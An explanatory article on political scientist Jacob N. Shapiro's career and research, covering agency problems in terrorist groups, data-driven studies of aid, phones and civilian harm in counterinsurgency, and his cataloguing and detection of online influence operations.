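# Jacob N. Shapiro: career, books and research on conflict and online influence operations

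## How did Shapiro go from the Navy to studying how terrorist groups are run?

Jacob N. Shapiro is a political scientist at Princeton University who studies political violence and, more recently, covert political campaigns online. He is the John Foster Dulles Professor in International Affairs and, since 2025, Vice Dean for Strategic Initiatives at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs. His first book, *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), is about how terrorist groups manage their own members. He then wrote *Small Wars, Big Data* (2018) with Eli Berman and Joseph Felter. It is about insurgency, an armed campaign against a government by a weaker group that depends on hiding among civilians. According to Princeton University, he also co-founded the Empirical Studies of Conflict Project (ESOC), a consortium of universities that collects detailed data on political violence, and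 leads the Accelerator Initiative, which builds infrastructure for research on how societies produce and receive information.

The dates of Shapiro's career come from his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). He earned a BA in political science at the University of Michigan in 1997 and served as a naval officer from 1998 to 2002, with Special Boat Team 20 and aboard the destroyer USS Arthur W. Radford. He then spent three years as a reserve officer with the Office of Naval Intelligence and the Naval Warfare Development Command, overlapping with graduate school. By 2004 he held a fellowship at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, the first of four there, and in 2007 he completed an MA in economics and a PhD in political science at Stanford. He joined Princeton as an assistant professor in 2008 and became a full professor in 2016. He was also chief scientist (2013–2018) and president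 (2016–2019) of a company called Giant Oak.

Shapiro was already studying how terrorist groups are run by the spring of 2005, when he gave two seminar talks at Stanford, "The Greedy Terrorist" and "The Terrorist's Challenge: Security, Efficiency, Control". That summer he taught a master's seminar on terrorist financing at the Naval Postgraduate School. The timing of the second talk matters a little for judging his later work. Its title sums up most of the theory he went on to publish, and he gave the talk some months before the team he worked with received the documents that made the theory vivid.

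### Al-Qa'ida's office files

Those documents came from Harmony, a US Defense Department database of papers that American and allied forces had captured. CBS News reports that the Combating Terrorism Center, a research group at the US Military Academy at West Point, received 28 declassified items from the database in late 2005. Shapiro was on the team that analysed them, led by Joseph Felter, then a lieutenant colonel. The center published the analysis as *Harmony and Disharmony* in 2006.

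Much of the material is surprisingly dull. The Combating Terrorism Center lists an employment contract with a breakdown of staff benefits, a set of bylaws with job descriptions, and a personnel review. The material also includes letters from Osama bin Laden and a long analysis of the failed uprising against the Syrian government in the 1970s and early 1980s.

Shapiro was the primary author of the report's theoretical chapter. He criticized published analyses of terrorism for tending to treat a group's members as equally devoted and agreed on tactics. To explain the many quarrels in the captured letters, he borrowed from economics the idea of an agency problem, which is the difficulty a leader has in getting subordinates with different aims to act as the leader wants when their actions are hard to observe. In his version, the problem arises only when the leader has to delegate, can neither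 watch the subordinate perfectly nor be sure of punishing misconduct, and has different aims from the subordinate.

A terrorist group meets the first two conditions almost by definition. A leader in hiding cannot personally plan every attack or deliver all the cash. Punishing members is also risky, because an aggrieved member can go to the authorities. Jamal Ahmed Al Fadl stole money from al-Qa'ida and fled when his superiors found out. He then approached the US government and later testified for it.

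Shapiro used attrition to explain why the people who handle a terrorist group's money can want different things from its leaders and fighters. Recruits vary in how much they will sacrifice, and the most devoted tend to volunteer for the most dangerous work, so they die or go to prison at a higher rate. Groups usually give finance and logistics to long-serving members. The people holding the money are therefore, on average, more cautious and less committed than either the leaders or the fighters. Using data on 366 members of al-Qa'ida and allied groups, compiled by the researcher Marc Sageman, Shapiro found that financiers consistently survived at a higher rate than operatives. Of 32 financiers and logisticians whom governments removed from the movement between January 2001 and December 2003, only one died. He added in a footnote that light sentences for financiers may not be a bad thing,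 since they help keep the group inefficient.

Operatives, however, usually want more violence than their leaders do. People who are good at violence often like using it. Living underground cuts cells off from ordinary people, so they lose their sense of what the public will tolerate. Factions also compete for prominence. In October 2003 the leaders of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian group, decided to make the district of Poso a quiet haven for ideological work. Local members attacked Christians there anyway, which drew the government's attention and cost the group its haven.

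### Why control leaves a trail

A leader who knows all this can pay out money in small instalments to see what each one buys. He can also demand accounts, punish offenders, encourage members to marry into one another's families, or make recruits commit a crime before he trusts them. Each of these measures gives the authorities something to find. Small instalments require more transfers and messages, marriages create ties that investigators can trace, and an initiation crime gives the police a reason to look at the recruit.

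The best illustration of Shapiro's dilemma is an e-mail that Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, sent in 1999 to the head of a cell in Yemen, complaining that the man was overspending and not reporting his expenses properly. After the fall of Kabul in 2001, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought al-Zawahiri's computer, which held the group's internal correspondence, in a local shop. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF forum (2021) applied the dilemma to bin Laden himself, whom US intelligence found after identifying his courier.

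In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), Shapiro turned the chapter into a general theory and tested it on groups going back to the 1880s. The dilemma is that leaders need both control and secrecy, but more of one means less of the other. They face one tradeoff between security and financial efficiency, and another between security and control over targets. In the first, when a leader checks the books less, the group is safer but more money goes missing.

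The 2006 chapter illustrates this with a diagram familiar from introductory economics. Security is on the vertical axis and control is on the horizontal, and a downward-sloping line marks the combinations a group can achieve. Each curve joins combinations that would give the group equal political impact, and a leader picks the point where the line touches the highest curve. Police pressure lowers the security end of the line and sowing dissension pulls in the control end, so either one leaves the group on a lower curve, with less political impact.

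What, then, makes one group run a tight ship and another a loose one? As Francesco Marone (2014) sets out the argument in his review for *Terrorism and Political Violence*, Shapiro names four factors:

- the pressure the state puts on the group's security
- how discriminate its violence has to be to serve its political goal
- how far the preferences of leaders and operatives diverge
- how uncertain operatives are about which attacks would help the cause

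An example with invented numbers shows how the first three work. Suppose a leader sends a cell $10,000 a month and would value its loss at $100,000. He can ask for no reports, monthly reports or weekly reports. More reports mean less theft and fewer attacks that embarrass the cause, but they also give the police more chances to intercept something. The leader puts a dollar value on the embarrassment too.

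| Reports | Money wasted | Harm from unwanted attacks | Monthly risk of detection (expected loss) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $6,000 | 2% ($2,000) | $12,000 |
| Monthly | $2,000 | $3,000 | 5% ($5,000) | $10,000 |
| Weekly | $1,000 | $1,000 | 11% ($11,000) | $13,000 |

The leader asks for a monthly report and puts up with some theft. Now let the police double every risk of detection. The totals become $14,000, $15,000 and $24,000, and he does best to stop asking for reports at all. He is $4,000 a month worse off than before, entirely because of theft and unwanted violence; his expected losses to the police have actually fallen by $1,000. (That is an uncomfortable result for anyone living near the cell, since pressure on the group has produced more unauthorised attacks.)

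If the risks are the original ones but the group depends on a public that hates indiscriminate killing, unwanted attacks might do three times the harm. The totals would then be $24,000, $16,000 and $15,000, and weekly reports would be the best choice despite the danger. If the operatives wanted exactly what the leader wanted, he would have no theft or unwanted violence to prevent and would never ask for a report.

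The fourth factor is harder to put in a table. Roughly, operatives who cannot tell which attacks would help their group need guidance, and giving it requires sending messages.

The numbers were chosen to make the switches happen, and with other numbers the leader might not have switched. Shapiro and his colleagues conceded in 2006 that how a group rebalances security and control depends on the exact shape of its curves, which vary from group to group. The theory is therefore more reliable in predicting that pressure or dissension will harm a group in some way than in predicting how the group will respond.

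### The evidence

Shapiro tested the argument in three ways, according to Marone. He began with 108 autobiographies and memoirs by current or former members of 40 groups, and found that agency problems were frequent and that many of the groups kept paperwork. Memoirs are an odd source for this, but Shapiro argues that their writers would tend to play down squabbling and leave out office routine, so both were probably more common than the books suggest. That seems right about routine but is less convincing about squabbles, because someone who fell out with his leaders has good reason to write about it.

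In 2007 coalition forces in north-west Iraq captured a batch of internal papers from al-Qa'ida in Iraq, now called the Sinjar records. The records contain memos, personnel forms, organisation charts and arguments over tactics and spending, and they show the group becoming more bureaucratic over time. Shapiro regards them as a fairly clean test of his theory because nobody had them when he developed it, and the 2006 chapter supports this, since it already contains the main propositions. But Marone notes that the records are not a random sample, and groups that write nothing down leave no files to capture. The Sinjar papers are therefore good evidence that one very dangerous organisation accepted the risks of paperwork, but they don't show how common that choice is.

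In the last test, Shapiro compared groups within the same conflict, so that they faced much the same state. In Russia between 1878 and 1909, he looked at anarchists, the Socialist Revolutionaries and the Social Democrats, who differed in how uncertain their operatives were about what would serve the cause. In Northern Ireland from the 1960s to 2003, he compared the Provisional IRA with two loyalist paramilitaries, the Ulster Volunteer Force and the Ulster Defence Association. These groups differed in how discriminate their violence had to be. For the Palestinian case, from 1989 to 2005, he compared Fatah and Hamas, which differed in the size of the gap between leaders' and operatives' preferences.

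The design is sensible, and Shapiro claims only that the differences between the groups are consistent with agency theory. Three conflicts and a handful of organisations can hardly rule out rival explanations. Unfortunately, the design is least informative about state pressure, which is the one factor it tries to hold steady and the one governments control most directly.

### What the reviewers made of it

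The book won the Edgar S. Furniss Book Award, which the Mershon Center's announcement (2015) describes as an annual prize for a first book that makes an exceptional contribution to the study of national and international security. Earlier winners include John Mearsheimer, Barry Posen and Stephen Walt. Barak Mendelsohn, in *Perspectives on Politics*, ranked the book among the most important contributions to terrorism studies in a decade, according to review extracts that the bookseller Powell's reprints.

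Anita McGahan, a management scholar at the University of Toronto, reviewed Shapiro's book for *Administrative Science Quarterly* and was persuaded by its central argument that officials, scholars and the public would all gain from understanding terrorist groups as organisations. The opening of her review, in Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), also addresses how al-Qa'ida managed the attacks of 11 September 2001 if secrecy hampers terrorist groups so much. Shapiro's answer is that the attacks are "the exception that proves the rule". In Afghanistan before 2001, al-Qa'ida had a degree of safety that terrorist groups no longer have, and without it they cannot mount attacks on that scale. This fits the theory well enough, since a group with a haven can keep accounts and send orders at little risk. It also means that the reassurance McGahan takes from the book holds only as long as there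 are no new havens.

Marone, who otherwise admired the book, raises the most searching objection, which concerns the Provisional IRA. Between 1976 and 1979 the IRA reorganised, moving its military operations into cells, setting up an internal security squad, training members to resist interrogation and creating a Northern command. By Shapiro's account, the group became more secure and efficient without losing much control. He admits that this appears to contradict his framework, but replies that the IRA had adopted "new organizational technology" and that such innovations seem relatively rare in terrorism. Marone asks what counts as organisational technology and whether it really is so rare. He also wonders whether the book needed its game-theoretic model, and points out that Sun-Ki Chai had applied agency theory to rebel groups as early as 1993.

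Shapiro's reply is consistent with the diagram, because a better way of organising moves the whole line outwards and the leader still faces a trade-off along the new line. But the same explanation would fit any group that improved on both counts at once, so the theory needs an account of when groups find such methods, which Shapiro's reply does not give. The 2006 report also contains a small piece of evidence that such methods are not rare. In the captured post-mortem on Syria, the jihadist author discusses how to copy the way Italy's Red Brigades kept information in separate compartments while staying effective. Militants evidently do study one another's management, though this discussion does not show that they adopted the method.

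Raffaello Pantucci raised a different point in the *RUSI Journal*, though he meant it as praise. In the passage that Powell's quotes, he argues that political movements naturally try to build parallel structures of government, and so end up with the kind of bureaucracy that Shapiro sees as their weakness. If he is right, a group like al-Qa'ida in Iraq would keep files both to watch its own members and because it hopes to govern, and a personnel form would look much the same for either purpose.

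*Foundations of the Islamic State* (Johnston, Shapiro and colleagues, 2016) used a larger set of records from the same organisation, more than 140 declassified documents, to describe the management, finances, personnel policies and territorial plans of al-Qa'ida in Iraq and the Islamic State of Iraq, the forerunners of the Islamic State. In RAND's *Declassified Documents Provide Insight into Origins of the Islamic State* (2016), co-author Benjamin Bahney suggested targeting the group's training camps and the skilled fighters it sent home, alongside the existing campaign against its revenue and cash.

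## What did he and his colleagues learn from wartime data?

Files captured from an armed group are good evidence of how it manages its members, but they contain much less information about the civilians it hides among. Shapiro turned to the US military's records of its wars to study those civilians.

In graduate school, Shapiro was discouraged from studying terrorism because good data were so hard to find. He reckoned that anyone who wanted to work seriously on conflict had to spend a year or two building a dataset before starting the analysis. He and Joseph Felter thought about a remedy for about five years, according to Princeton University's *Shapiro brings scientific analysis to terrorism and counterterrorism research*, and ESOC began work in 2009. Felter was a Special Forces colonel with a Stanford doctorate who had spent much of his career in places with insurgencies. Eli Berman, an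 economist at the University of California, San Diego, led the work on theory. Their colleague Nils Weidmann described Shapiro's strength as knowing particular conflicts in detail while also being very good at statistics. Shapiro was ESOC's co-director from 2009 to 2019 and its managing director in 2019–21 and 2023–24, and he has been its director since 2024.

ESOC's main early grant came from the Minerva Research Initiative, a Defense Department programme that pays for social science at universities. The Daily Princetonian put the grant at $8.4 million in *Shapiro awarded $8.4 million by Department of Defense* (2009). Shapiro's CV now lists it as $9.9 million over six years, and an extension year may explain the difference. Shapiro said that the department put no restrictions on the research and would not review it before publication. In *Terrorism, Governance, and Development* (2016), Shapiro,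 Berman and colleagues reported to the Air Force that the team had published 44 journal articles by the end of the grant. The International Studies Association gave Shapiro its Karl Deutsch Award in 2016.

### The military's records

A funder that doesn't review results can still decide which records to release. For Iraq, the military gave ESOC its "significant activity" reports, or SIGACTs, which list the time, place and type of each incident but omit the unit involved and its casualties. Such micro-level data describe single events, places or people rather than national totals. ESOC later opened an online archive covering six countries. Shapiro wanted to spare other scholars the years his team had spent collecting data, he said in *Empirical Studies of Conflict Project launches data archive*, an announcement from CISAC, his old center at Stanford.

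In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011), Berman, Shapiro and Felter started with 193,264 of these reports, from February 2004 to December 2008. They removed attacks clearly aimed at civilians or rival insurgents, which left 168,730. They acknowledge two weaknesses in the reports. Soldiers recorded violence among Iraqis only when they were present, so the database badly undercounts sectarian killing. Units also differed in what they thought worth reporting, though the researchers knew of no evidence that these differences were related to what they were studying.

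That did not satisfy A. Claver of the Dutch defence ministry and S. Willmetts of Leiden University, who reviewed *Small Wars, Big Data* for Militaire Spectator. They cite a study by Ben Connable in which one interviewee guessed that 10 to 20 percent of attack reports miscategorized the attack. Connable thought that such anecdotes could not discredit the whole database, but that its accuracy would also be hard to prove.

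Random mistakes like these mostly make the results less precise. Errors that vary with troop presence are more worrying, and the book shows how they could arise. In Kamdesh, a district of Afghanistan, recorded incidents fell between 2010 and 2012 because the coalition had almost entirely left and the Taliban had nobody to fight.

### A game with three players

The central idea of *Small Wars, Big Data* (2018) is that when a strong government fights a weak rebel group, the scarce resource is knowledge of who and where the rebels are. Soldiers with this knowledge can stop almost any attack, and the rebels' neighbours often have it. In 2006 a Shia sheikh in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar told Sunni colleagues on the council, "Some of you know who they are," referring to the insurgents.

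The 2011 paper had already modeled this idea as a game, adapting a model of street gangs by the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen. The government chooses how much to spend on local services and how hard to fight, while the rebels choose how much violence to attempt. Civilians see these choices and then decide whether to inform on the rebels, which they can do anonymously. If nobody informs, the attacks succeed. If someone does, the government's chance of stopping them rises with its military effort.

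Under government control, civilians get services worth *g* to them, but they may dislike living under that government, which costs them *n*. Under rebel control they get no services and suffer harm *v* from the fighting. They inform if *g* − *n* is greater than −*v*, which is the same as

*n* < *g* + *v*

Neither side knows *n* exactly. In the inequality, rebel violence counts in favour of informing, just as services do, so rebels who attack too much drive their neighbours to inform. Berman and colleagues see this in Anbar. Residents of the province had known for years who the insurgents were, but some local leaders began sharing information only in late spring 2006. Violence spiked briefly that summer, then fell steadily until the end of 2007.

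To illustrate the inequality with invented numbers, suppose *n* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, troops always succeed if somebody informs, and the rebels want to maximize expected damage, which is *v* times the chance that nobody informs. If services are worth 2, the rebels do best to attempt violence of 4. Civilians then inform 60% of the time and expected damage is 1.6, compared with 1.5 for attempted violence of 3 or 5. If the government raises services to 4, the rebels do best to cut violence to 3.

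Now put services back to 2 and let the rebels punish informers, at a cost to each informer of 2. Civilians need more persuading, and the rebels can afford to raise violence to 5. A phone line that lets people inform safely would bring it back down to 4. Deaths caused by government troops work like a stronger leaning towards the rebels, so they reduce informing and increase violence. (All this holds the government's own military effort fixed. If it can respond freely, some of the predictions become ambiguous.)

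Civilians in this model don't have to like the government, which is the main difference from the older talk of winning "hearts and minds". Griffiths thought this was one of the book's most useful points for soldiers, since a single tip can be enough (*Lessons From the Long War*, 2019).

The model rests on an odd assumption, that civilians lose government services if the rebels take control. The journal's editor told the three authors that this was jarring, and they added some evidence for it. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who ran small aid projects in Afghanistan, 61% said they would halt a project if local people increased their support for anti-government groups. The assumption fits a clinic's budget better than a road, which nobody can take back once it is built. The authors concede that their prediction about aid would fail if all services were unconditional.

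### Does aid reduce violence?

Iraqi districts that received more reconstruction money also had more violence, as one would expect if the Americans spent most where they were under attack. In the 2011 paper, Shapiro and his colleagues therefore compared each district with itself over time. They covered 104 districts in ten half-year periods and allowed for separate trends in Sunni, Shia, Kurdish and mixed areas. They focused on about $3.1 billion for 29,975 local projects, nearly all of it from the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP), which gave officers money to meet local needs.

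When CERP spending rose in a district, attacks fell. The effect was larger for smaller projects and for spending from 2007 on. Shapiro and his colleagues found little evidence that other kinds of reconstruction spending helped. In an early version of the paper, quoted by the economist Chris Blattman in *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?*, each extra dollar of CERP spending per head predicted 1.9 fewer violent incidents per 100,000 people. The published data average about 59 incidents per 100,000 people and $10.56 of CERP spending per head in each half-year.

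Comparing a district with itself over time removes the influence of geography and lasting loyalties, but not of things that changed along with the spending, such as the large increase in US troops in 2007. Berman, Felter and Shapiro returned to this problem with Erin Troland in 2013 and found that aid reduced violence more where there were more troops. This fits the model, since soldiers can act on the tips that services produce. Commanders might also have started projects when they saw a neighbourhood calming down, and that possibility is harder to exclude.

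Results from other countries were less encouraging, including some from ESOC's own researchers. Tiffany Chou, a graduate student on the Minerva grant, studied three aid programmes in Afghanistan and found no clear effect on rebel attacks. Even small CERP projects, the kind that had worked best in Iraq, did not seem to reduce them.

In the Philippines, Benjamin Crost, Felter and Patrick Johnston examined a large development programme that accepted only municipalities below a poverty cut-off. Municipalities just below the line should resemble those just above it, so a difference between them is probably due to the programme. The programme was associated with an increase of 85 to 110 percent in annual casualties, according to Griffiths. Most of the increase came from insurgent attacks early on, while officials were still preparing the programme, and the researchers think the rebels were trying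 to sabotage it before it could win people over. If so, the rebels shared the theory's expectation that aid would hurt them, although residents still faced more violence.

Shapiro and his colleagues reply that aid works only under certain conditions. Berman told CISAC that a project is likely to reduce violence if it is modest (costing less than about $50,000), secure against destruction and extortion, informed by people who know development work, and conditional on government forces holding the area. These conditions are more than excuses for bad results, because the 2011 model already implied that services do more when the government knows what people want, when it can withdraw them, and when troops are there to use the tips. In an encouraging later experiment in the Philippines, Crost, Felter and Johnston found that conditional cash transfers substantially reduced conflict in villages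 randomly chosen to receive them. Many villagers believed that the payments depended on the state of the insurgency in their area.

But with four conditions, it is easy to blame almost any failure on a missing one. Shapiro and colleagues list troop numbers, weak conditionality, poor delivery and measurement problems as possible reasons why the small projects in Afghanistan had no observable effect. Their preliminary look at small projects that a US aid office ran directly, without the usual contractors, found none either. A better test would score projects on the four conditions before looking at the violence.

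Berman, Michael Callen, Felter and Shapiro found that attacks on government and allied forces in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines did not rise with unemployment and, if anything, fell. This challenges the belief, which leads many governments to spend money in war zones, that young men with jobs won't take up arms. The researchers favour the explanation that information gets cheaper when people are poor, so each dollar spent on informants buys more.

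### Phones

Mobile phones could help either side. Insurgents can use them to set off bombs and coordinate attacks. Their leaders can also use them to monitor ordinary members, as Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* points out. That would ease the problem of control described in *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, but like the book's other remedies, it creates something for the authorities to find, in this case calls they can intercept. Civilians can use phones to give the army tips without being seen at a base.

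Combatants have disagreed about which side gains from phone networks. Florio (2020), in *SWJ Book Review*, recounts from *Small Wars, Big Data* that in Nigeria in 2012–13 the government and the jihadist group Boko Haram each shut down phone networks, believing this would hurt the other. The Taliban attacked phone towers in Afghanistan, while insurgents in Iraq threatened phone companies for building them too slowly.

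Mobile phone coverage seems to have reduced insurgent violence in Iraq. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) used data from Zain Iraq, the country's largest mobile operator, to follow the network's growth from 2004 to 2009. Better coverage in a district was associated with fewer insurgent attacks for most of the war. They also compared violence around each new tower before and after the company switched it on. Where a tower brought substantial new coverage, violence fell by about 40 percent of the average level in such areas. Towers that only added capacity to existing coverage had no such effect. If the company had simply built towers when places became safer, violence should have dropped around both kinds. A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, very little by the standards of the Iraq war.

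The study can't show whether tips or intercepted calls were responsible, because the military keeps data on both secret. It therefore supports the information model but doesn't confirm that civilians supplied the information.

Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Africa in 2013. They divided the continent into squares 55 kilometres across and found that new phone coverage raised the chance of a recorded armed conflict event in the following year by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Shapiro and Weidmann reply that many African governments lack the means to act on information about rebels, so tips help them less. They add that the African data depend heavily on news reports, and newspapers are more likely to report violence in places with phones. They admit in a footnote that reporting bias would have to be very large to explain the whole result, though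 they think the true effect is probably much smaller than the estimate.

The first reply seems more important because it limits what the Iraqi result can predict. With David Siegel, Shapiro built a model in which the effect of phones depends on which side gains more from them. The Iraqi estimate also depends on the timing of new towers having little to do with expected violence. That was not true in Afghanistan, where the largest operator planned around the fighting and often switched towers off when local Taliban commanders asked, so Shapiro and Weidmann did not attempt the same test there.

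### Civilian deaths

On 6 June 2010 the economist Radha Iyengar told General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, that attacks on the coalition rose after its troops killed civilians and stayed higher for 14 weeks. In *Book Excerpt*, Felter, Shapiro and Berman write that Iyengar was working with an advisory team Felter led, and that Shapiro and Berman also spent time with it. McChrystal was already asking troops to accept more risk in some situations, for instance by calling in fewer air strikes, a policy he called "courageous restraint".

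In a 2012 paper, Luke Condra and Shapiro reported a similar pattern in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. Insurgent violence rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. The pattern varied with local politics. Violence did not fall after killings by insurgents in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, and it did not rise after killings by the coalition in mixed areas.

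Attacks could also rise after a coalition killing because people wanted revenge, with no change in what civilians told anyone. Andrew Shaver and Shapiro (2021) therefore used newly declassified counts of tips to coalition forces. Tips became less frequent after the coalition killed civilians and more frequent after insurgents did. Griffiths, citing the book, puts the effect at almost one fewer tip per week for each civilian casualty the coalition caused, in data from 2007 and 2008. The tip counts are the most direct evidence for the model because they measure informing, which the other studies have to infer. In a 2025 paper, Condra, Shaver, Austin Wright and Shapiro returned to the link between civilian harm, informing and military operations.

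The effect of losing a tip is harder to estimate. Griffiths also reports that one extra tip cut mortar attacks by half and roadside bombs by 15 percent in the Iraqi city of Basra in 2006. Those drops seem too large for one tip to have caused. People may also inform more readily when the rebels are already losing, which would make each tip look more effective than it is.

Some of the contrary evidence comes from Jason Lyall, an investigator on the Minerva grant. With Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai, he surveyed 204 villages in the Pashtun heartland of the Taliban insurgency. Harm by the coalition reduced support for the coalition and raised support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not raise support for the coalition. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that civilians hold pro-government forces to a higher standard. In 2009 Lyall published evidence from Chechnya against the idea that harming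 civilians strengthens an insurgency. Claver and Willmetts complain that *Small Wars, Big Data* does not discuss how brute force succeeds in wars like Russia's in Chechnya. The omission matters because a theory that governments lose information when they abuse civilians should explain why some abusive governments win.

### Winning villages and winning wars

Griffiths, a Special Forces officer who taught at West Point, wrote that he would have fought differently if he had known the book's framework. On his first deployment, local leaders accepted aid projects and gave nothing in return, and civilians could give tips only by walking up to the gate in daylight. On his second, his unit concentrated on getting tips, and it captured insurgent financiers and forgers. He wanted the Army to add the book's lessons to its counterinsurgency manual, but he warned that they may not apply to most civil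 wars, which do not involve Western troops.

Claver and Willmetts doubt that better information can save every failing war effort. They object to the view in *Small Wars, Big Data* (2018) that American counterinsurgency in Vietnam was largely successful, since the United States lost, and ask whether more and better data would have changed the outcome. Berman, Felter and Shapiro accept part of this in the book, where they hold that the stronger side can almost always win the villages, but that this does not guarantee winning the war.

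Local gains might not add up to wider ones, partly because rebels could move next door. The phone study offers some evidence against this, since the drop in violence extended slightly beyond the area each tower covered. A deeper problem is that the 2011 model leaves out national politics. The government in the model aims to reduce the cost of violence and gives no weight to the welfare of the people it serves, and the model does not include whether they will accept that government once foreign troops leave. The paper notes, though, that a government could lower violence in the long run by paying to become more capable, and that a short-term occupying force might not do so.

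## Why did he turn to online influence operations, and what has he found?

In 2018, the year *Small Wars, Big Data* came out, Microsoft began funding Shapiro's Princeton Foreign Influence Tracker. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape the politics of a target population, and Shapiro studies those whose organisers hide their identity. ESOC's first report on the subject was *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Martin and Shapiro, 2019). In 2022–23 he was Special Advisor for Foreign Malign Influence at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

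In *The Disinformation Threat*, an interview with a University of California research institute, Shapiro (2021) gave part of the reason for his interest. He said that most people working on misinformation came from communications and computer science, and were not using what economists and political scientists knew to study the people who spread it for profit. He had seen a similar gap in research on terrorism and had addressed it by applying the agency problem. As in his earlier work, the data belonged to powerful organisations that had reasons not to share them.

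Shapiro has extensive ties to those organisations. His CV lists a seat on Facebook's Data Transparency Advisory Group in 2018–19. From 2020 to 2022 he sat on Twitter's academic advisory board and the advisory group for Birdwatch, its scheme for letting users add notes to misleading posts. Microsoft gave $764,950 for the influence tracker between 2018 and 2022, $1 million towards a new research institute in 2022, and $40,000 for work on AI risks in 2025. Google gave $93,000 for similar work in 2025.

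These ties matter because Shapiro has come to doubt that foreign campaigns have large effects, a conclusion that suits the companies that host them. But he is also a scholar of disinformation, and in the 2021 interview he named such scholars among the people with a motive to call it frightening.

### What counts as a campaign

In slides from August 2019, Alizadeh, Martin and Shapiro (2019) set out three criteria for including a campaign in ESOC's catalogue of online foreign influence efforts. One country must be trying to put content into another, the content must be made to look as if it came from the target country, and the campaign must have a clearly identifiable political objective.

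Their example is Project Lakhta, a Russian operation that began in 2014. Its staff at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg posed as Americans in social media posts written for Americans, so the operation was both foreign and disguised. It also had political aims, which by 2016 included damaging Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. State direction is the hardest part to establish, because the agency was nominally a private company. Counting its work as Russia's means accepting the evidence that its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was serving the Kremlin.

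The catalogue excludes the same message if the Russian state broadcaster RT publishes it under its own name, because nothing is disguised. It also excludes a website that invents a miracle cure to sell advertising, because no state is behind it. The team knew of at least 41 other influence efforts that met only some of the criteria.

None of the criteria depends on whether the posts are true, so a campaign of entirely accurate posts would count if Russian officials ran it under American names. Shapiro said in 2021 that his group was worried about "people creating false impressions of who they are".

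The first report covered 53 foreign campaigns against 24 countries. Russia ran 72% of them and Iran most of the rest. The campaigns lasted 2.2 years on average. In *Trends in Online Influence Efforts Version 2*, Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt (2020) added 20 campaigns that governments ran against their own citizens. The team's journal article, *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts Dataset* (2023), raised that number to 25. *Just How Influential Are Foreign Governments' Social Influence Campaigns?* (2024), an article by Princeton's policy school, SPIA, gives the latest foreign total and lists Russia, China and Iran as the leading perpetrators.

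| Published | Period covered | Foreign campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2013–2018 | 53 |
| 2020 | 2013–2019 | 76 |
| 2023 | 2011–early 2021 | 78 |
| 2024 | 2011 onwards | 107 |

The doubling since 2019 does not mean that foreign meddling has doubled, because a running total like this can only rise unless the team removes a case. Shapiro now dates the peak in new campaigns to 2018. He had already told a defence audience in August 2019 that the rate of new launches appeared to be dropping, according to NSI's *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (2019). A year later, however, Shapiro, Martin and Ilhardt (2020) titled a blog post *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly*.

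The catalogue draws on more than 1,000 media reports and 500 research reports, so it contains only campaigns that someone detected and wrote about. A campaign against the United States, which has many journalists and researchers, has a better chance of being included than one against Chad. Shapiro and Weidmann had raised the same kind of objection to the study of phones and conflict in Africa. Shapiro also stressed in the 2019 talk that campaigns were getting harder to detect. If that continued, some of the decline after the 2018 peak came from missed campaigns.

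### Spotting a campaign from its posts

Platforms can look for these campaigns in private records, such as where users log in, but outsiders usually have only the posts. In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (*Science Advances*, 2020), Meysam Alizadeh, Shapiro, Cody Buntain and Joshua Tucker asked whether posts alone were enough to detect a campaign.

Shapiro and his colleagues trained a program to distinguish posts that platforms had traced to Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns aimed at the United States from posts by ordinary American users, using features such as wording, hashtags and links. They repeated the process month by month and tested the program on posts it had not seen, including later posts and posts from unfamiliar accounts. The program did well across countries and platforms, though Russian posts were harder to identify than Venezuelan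 ones.

The method works because campaign staff write posts in bulk from instructions, so the posts resemble one another. *The Terrorist's Dilemma* describes a similar problem, in which a leader's efforts to control his members leave evidence for investigators to find. A troll farm that let its writers improvise would be harder to detect, but its managers would know less about what they were paying for.

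The program has to learn from examples of a campaign that has already been caught, so it may miss a new campaign that behaves differently. Alizadeh and Shapiro worked on this problem in 2023 with a method that needs only a few labelled examples. They also hold a US patent, published in 2026, on using machine learning to predict influence operations.

The rarity of campaign posts is a harder problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 posts in a million come from a campaign, and that a program catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 campaign posts and 9,990 innocent ones, so about eleven out of every twelve flags are mistakes. That might be accurate enough to help an investigator decide where to look, but a platform that deleted every flagged post would mostly be removing ordinary people's posts.

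### Do the campaigns work?

Shapiro gave his fullest recent assessment in an October 2025 talk, which the British research centre CREST summarised in *Disinformation* (2025). He said that by 2023 only China and Russia were still starting new foreign campaigns. Most governments had given up on covert online campaigns abroad, though many ran them at home, including in democracies such as Mexico. Direct exposure in the United States was tiny. Research on political persuasion suggested that small, short-lived effects were possible on less prominent issues, but there was little direct evidence that the campaigns had any effect. Hardly anyone had studied them in conflict zones, which is surprising given how much of the research on both subjects has come from Shapiro and his colleagues.

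Much of Shapiro's case that online influence operations have small effects rests on how little of this content there is. In 2021 he estimated that the tweets credibly attributed to foreign actors numbered between hundreds of thousands and millions in total, while American Twitter carried hundreds of millions a day. He also cited a study in *Science* that tracked everything a large sample of Americans read and watched, and found that fake news made up a fraction of 1 percent of it. If so little content really changed minds, he said, its makers were "the best damn political advertisers in the history of the world". In a 2024 paper with Kevin Greene and others, he reported that people who reach unreliable sites through web searches mostly get there by searching for a site they already know.

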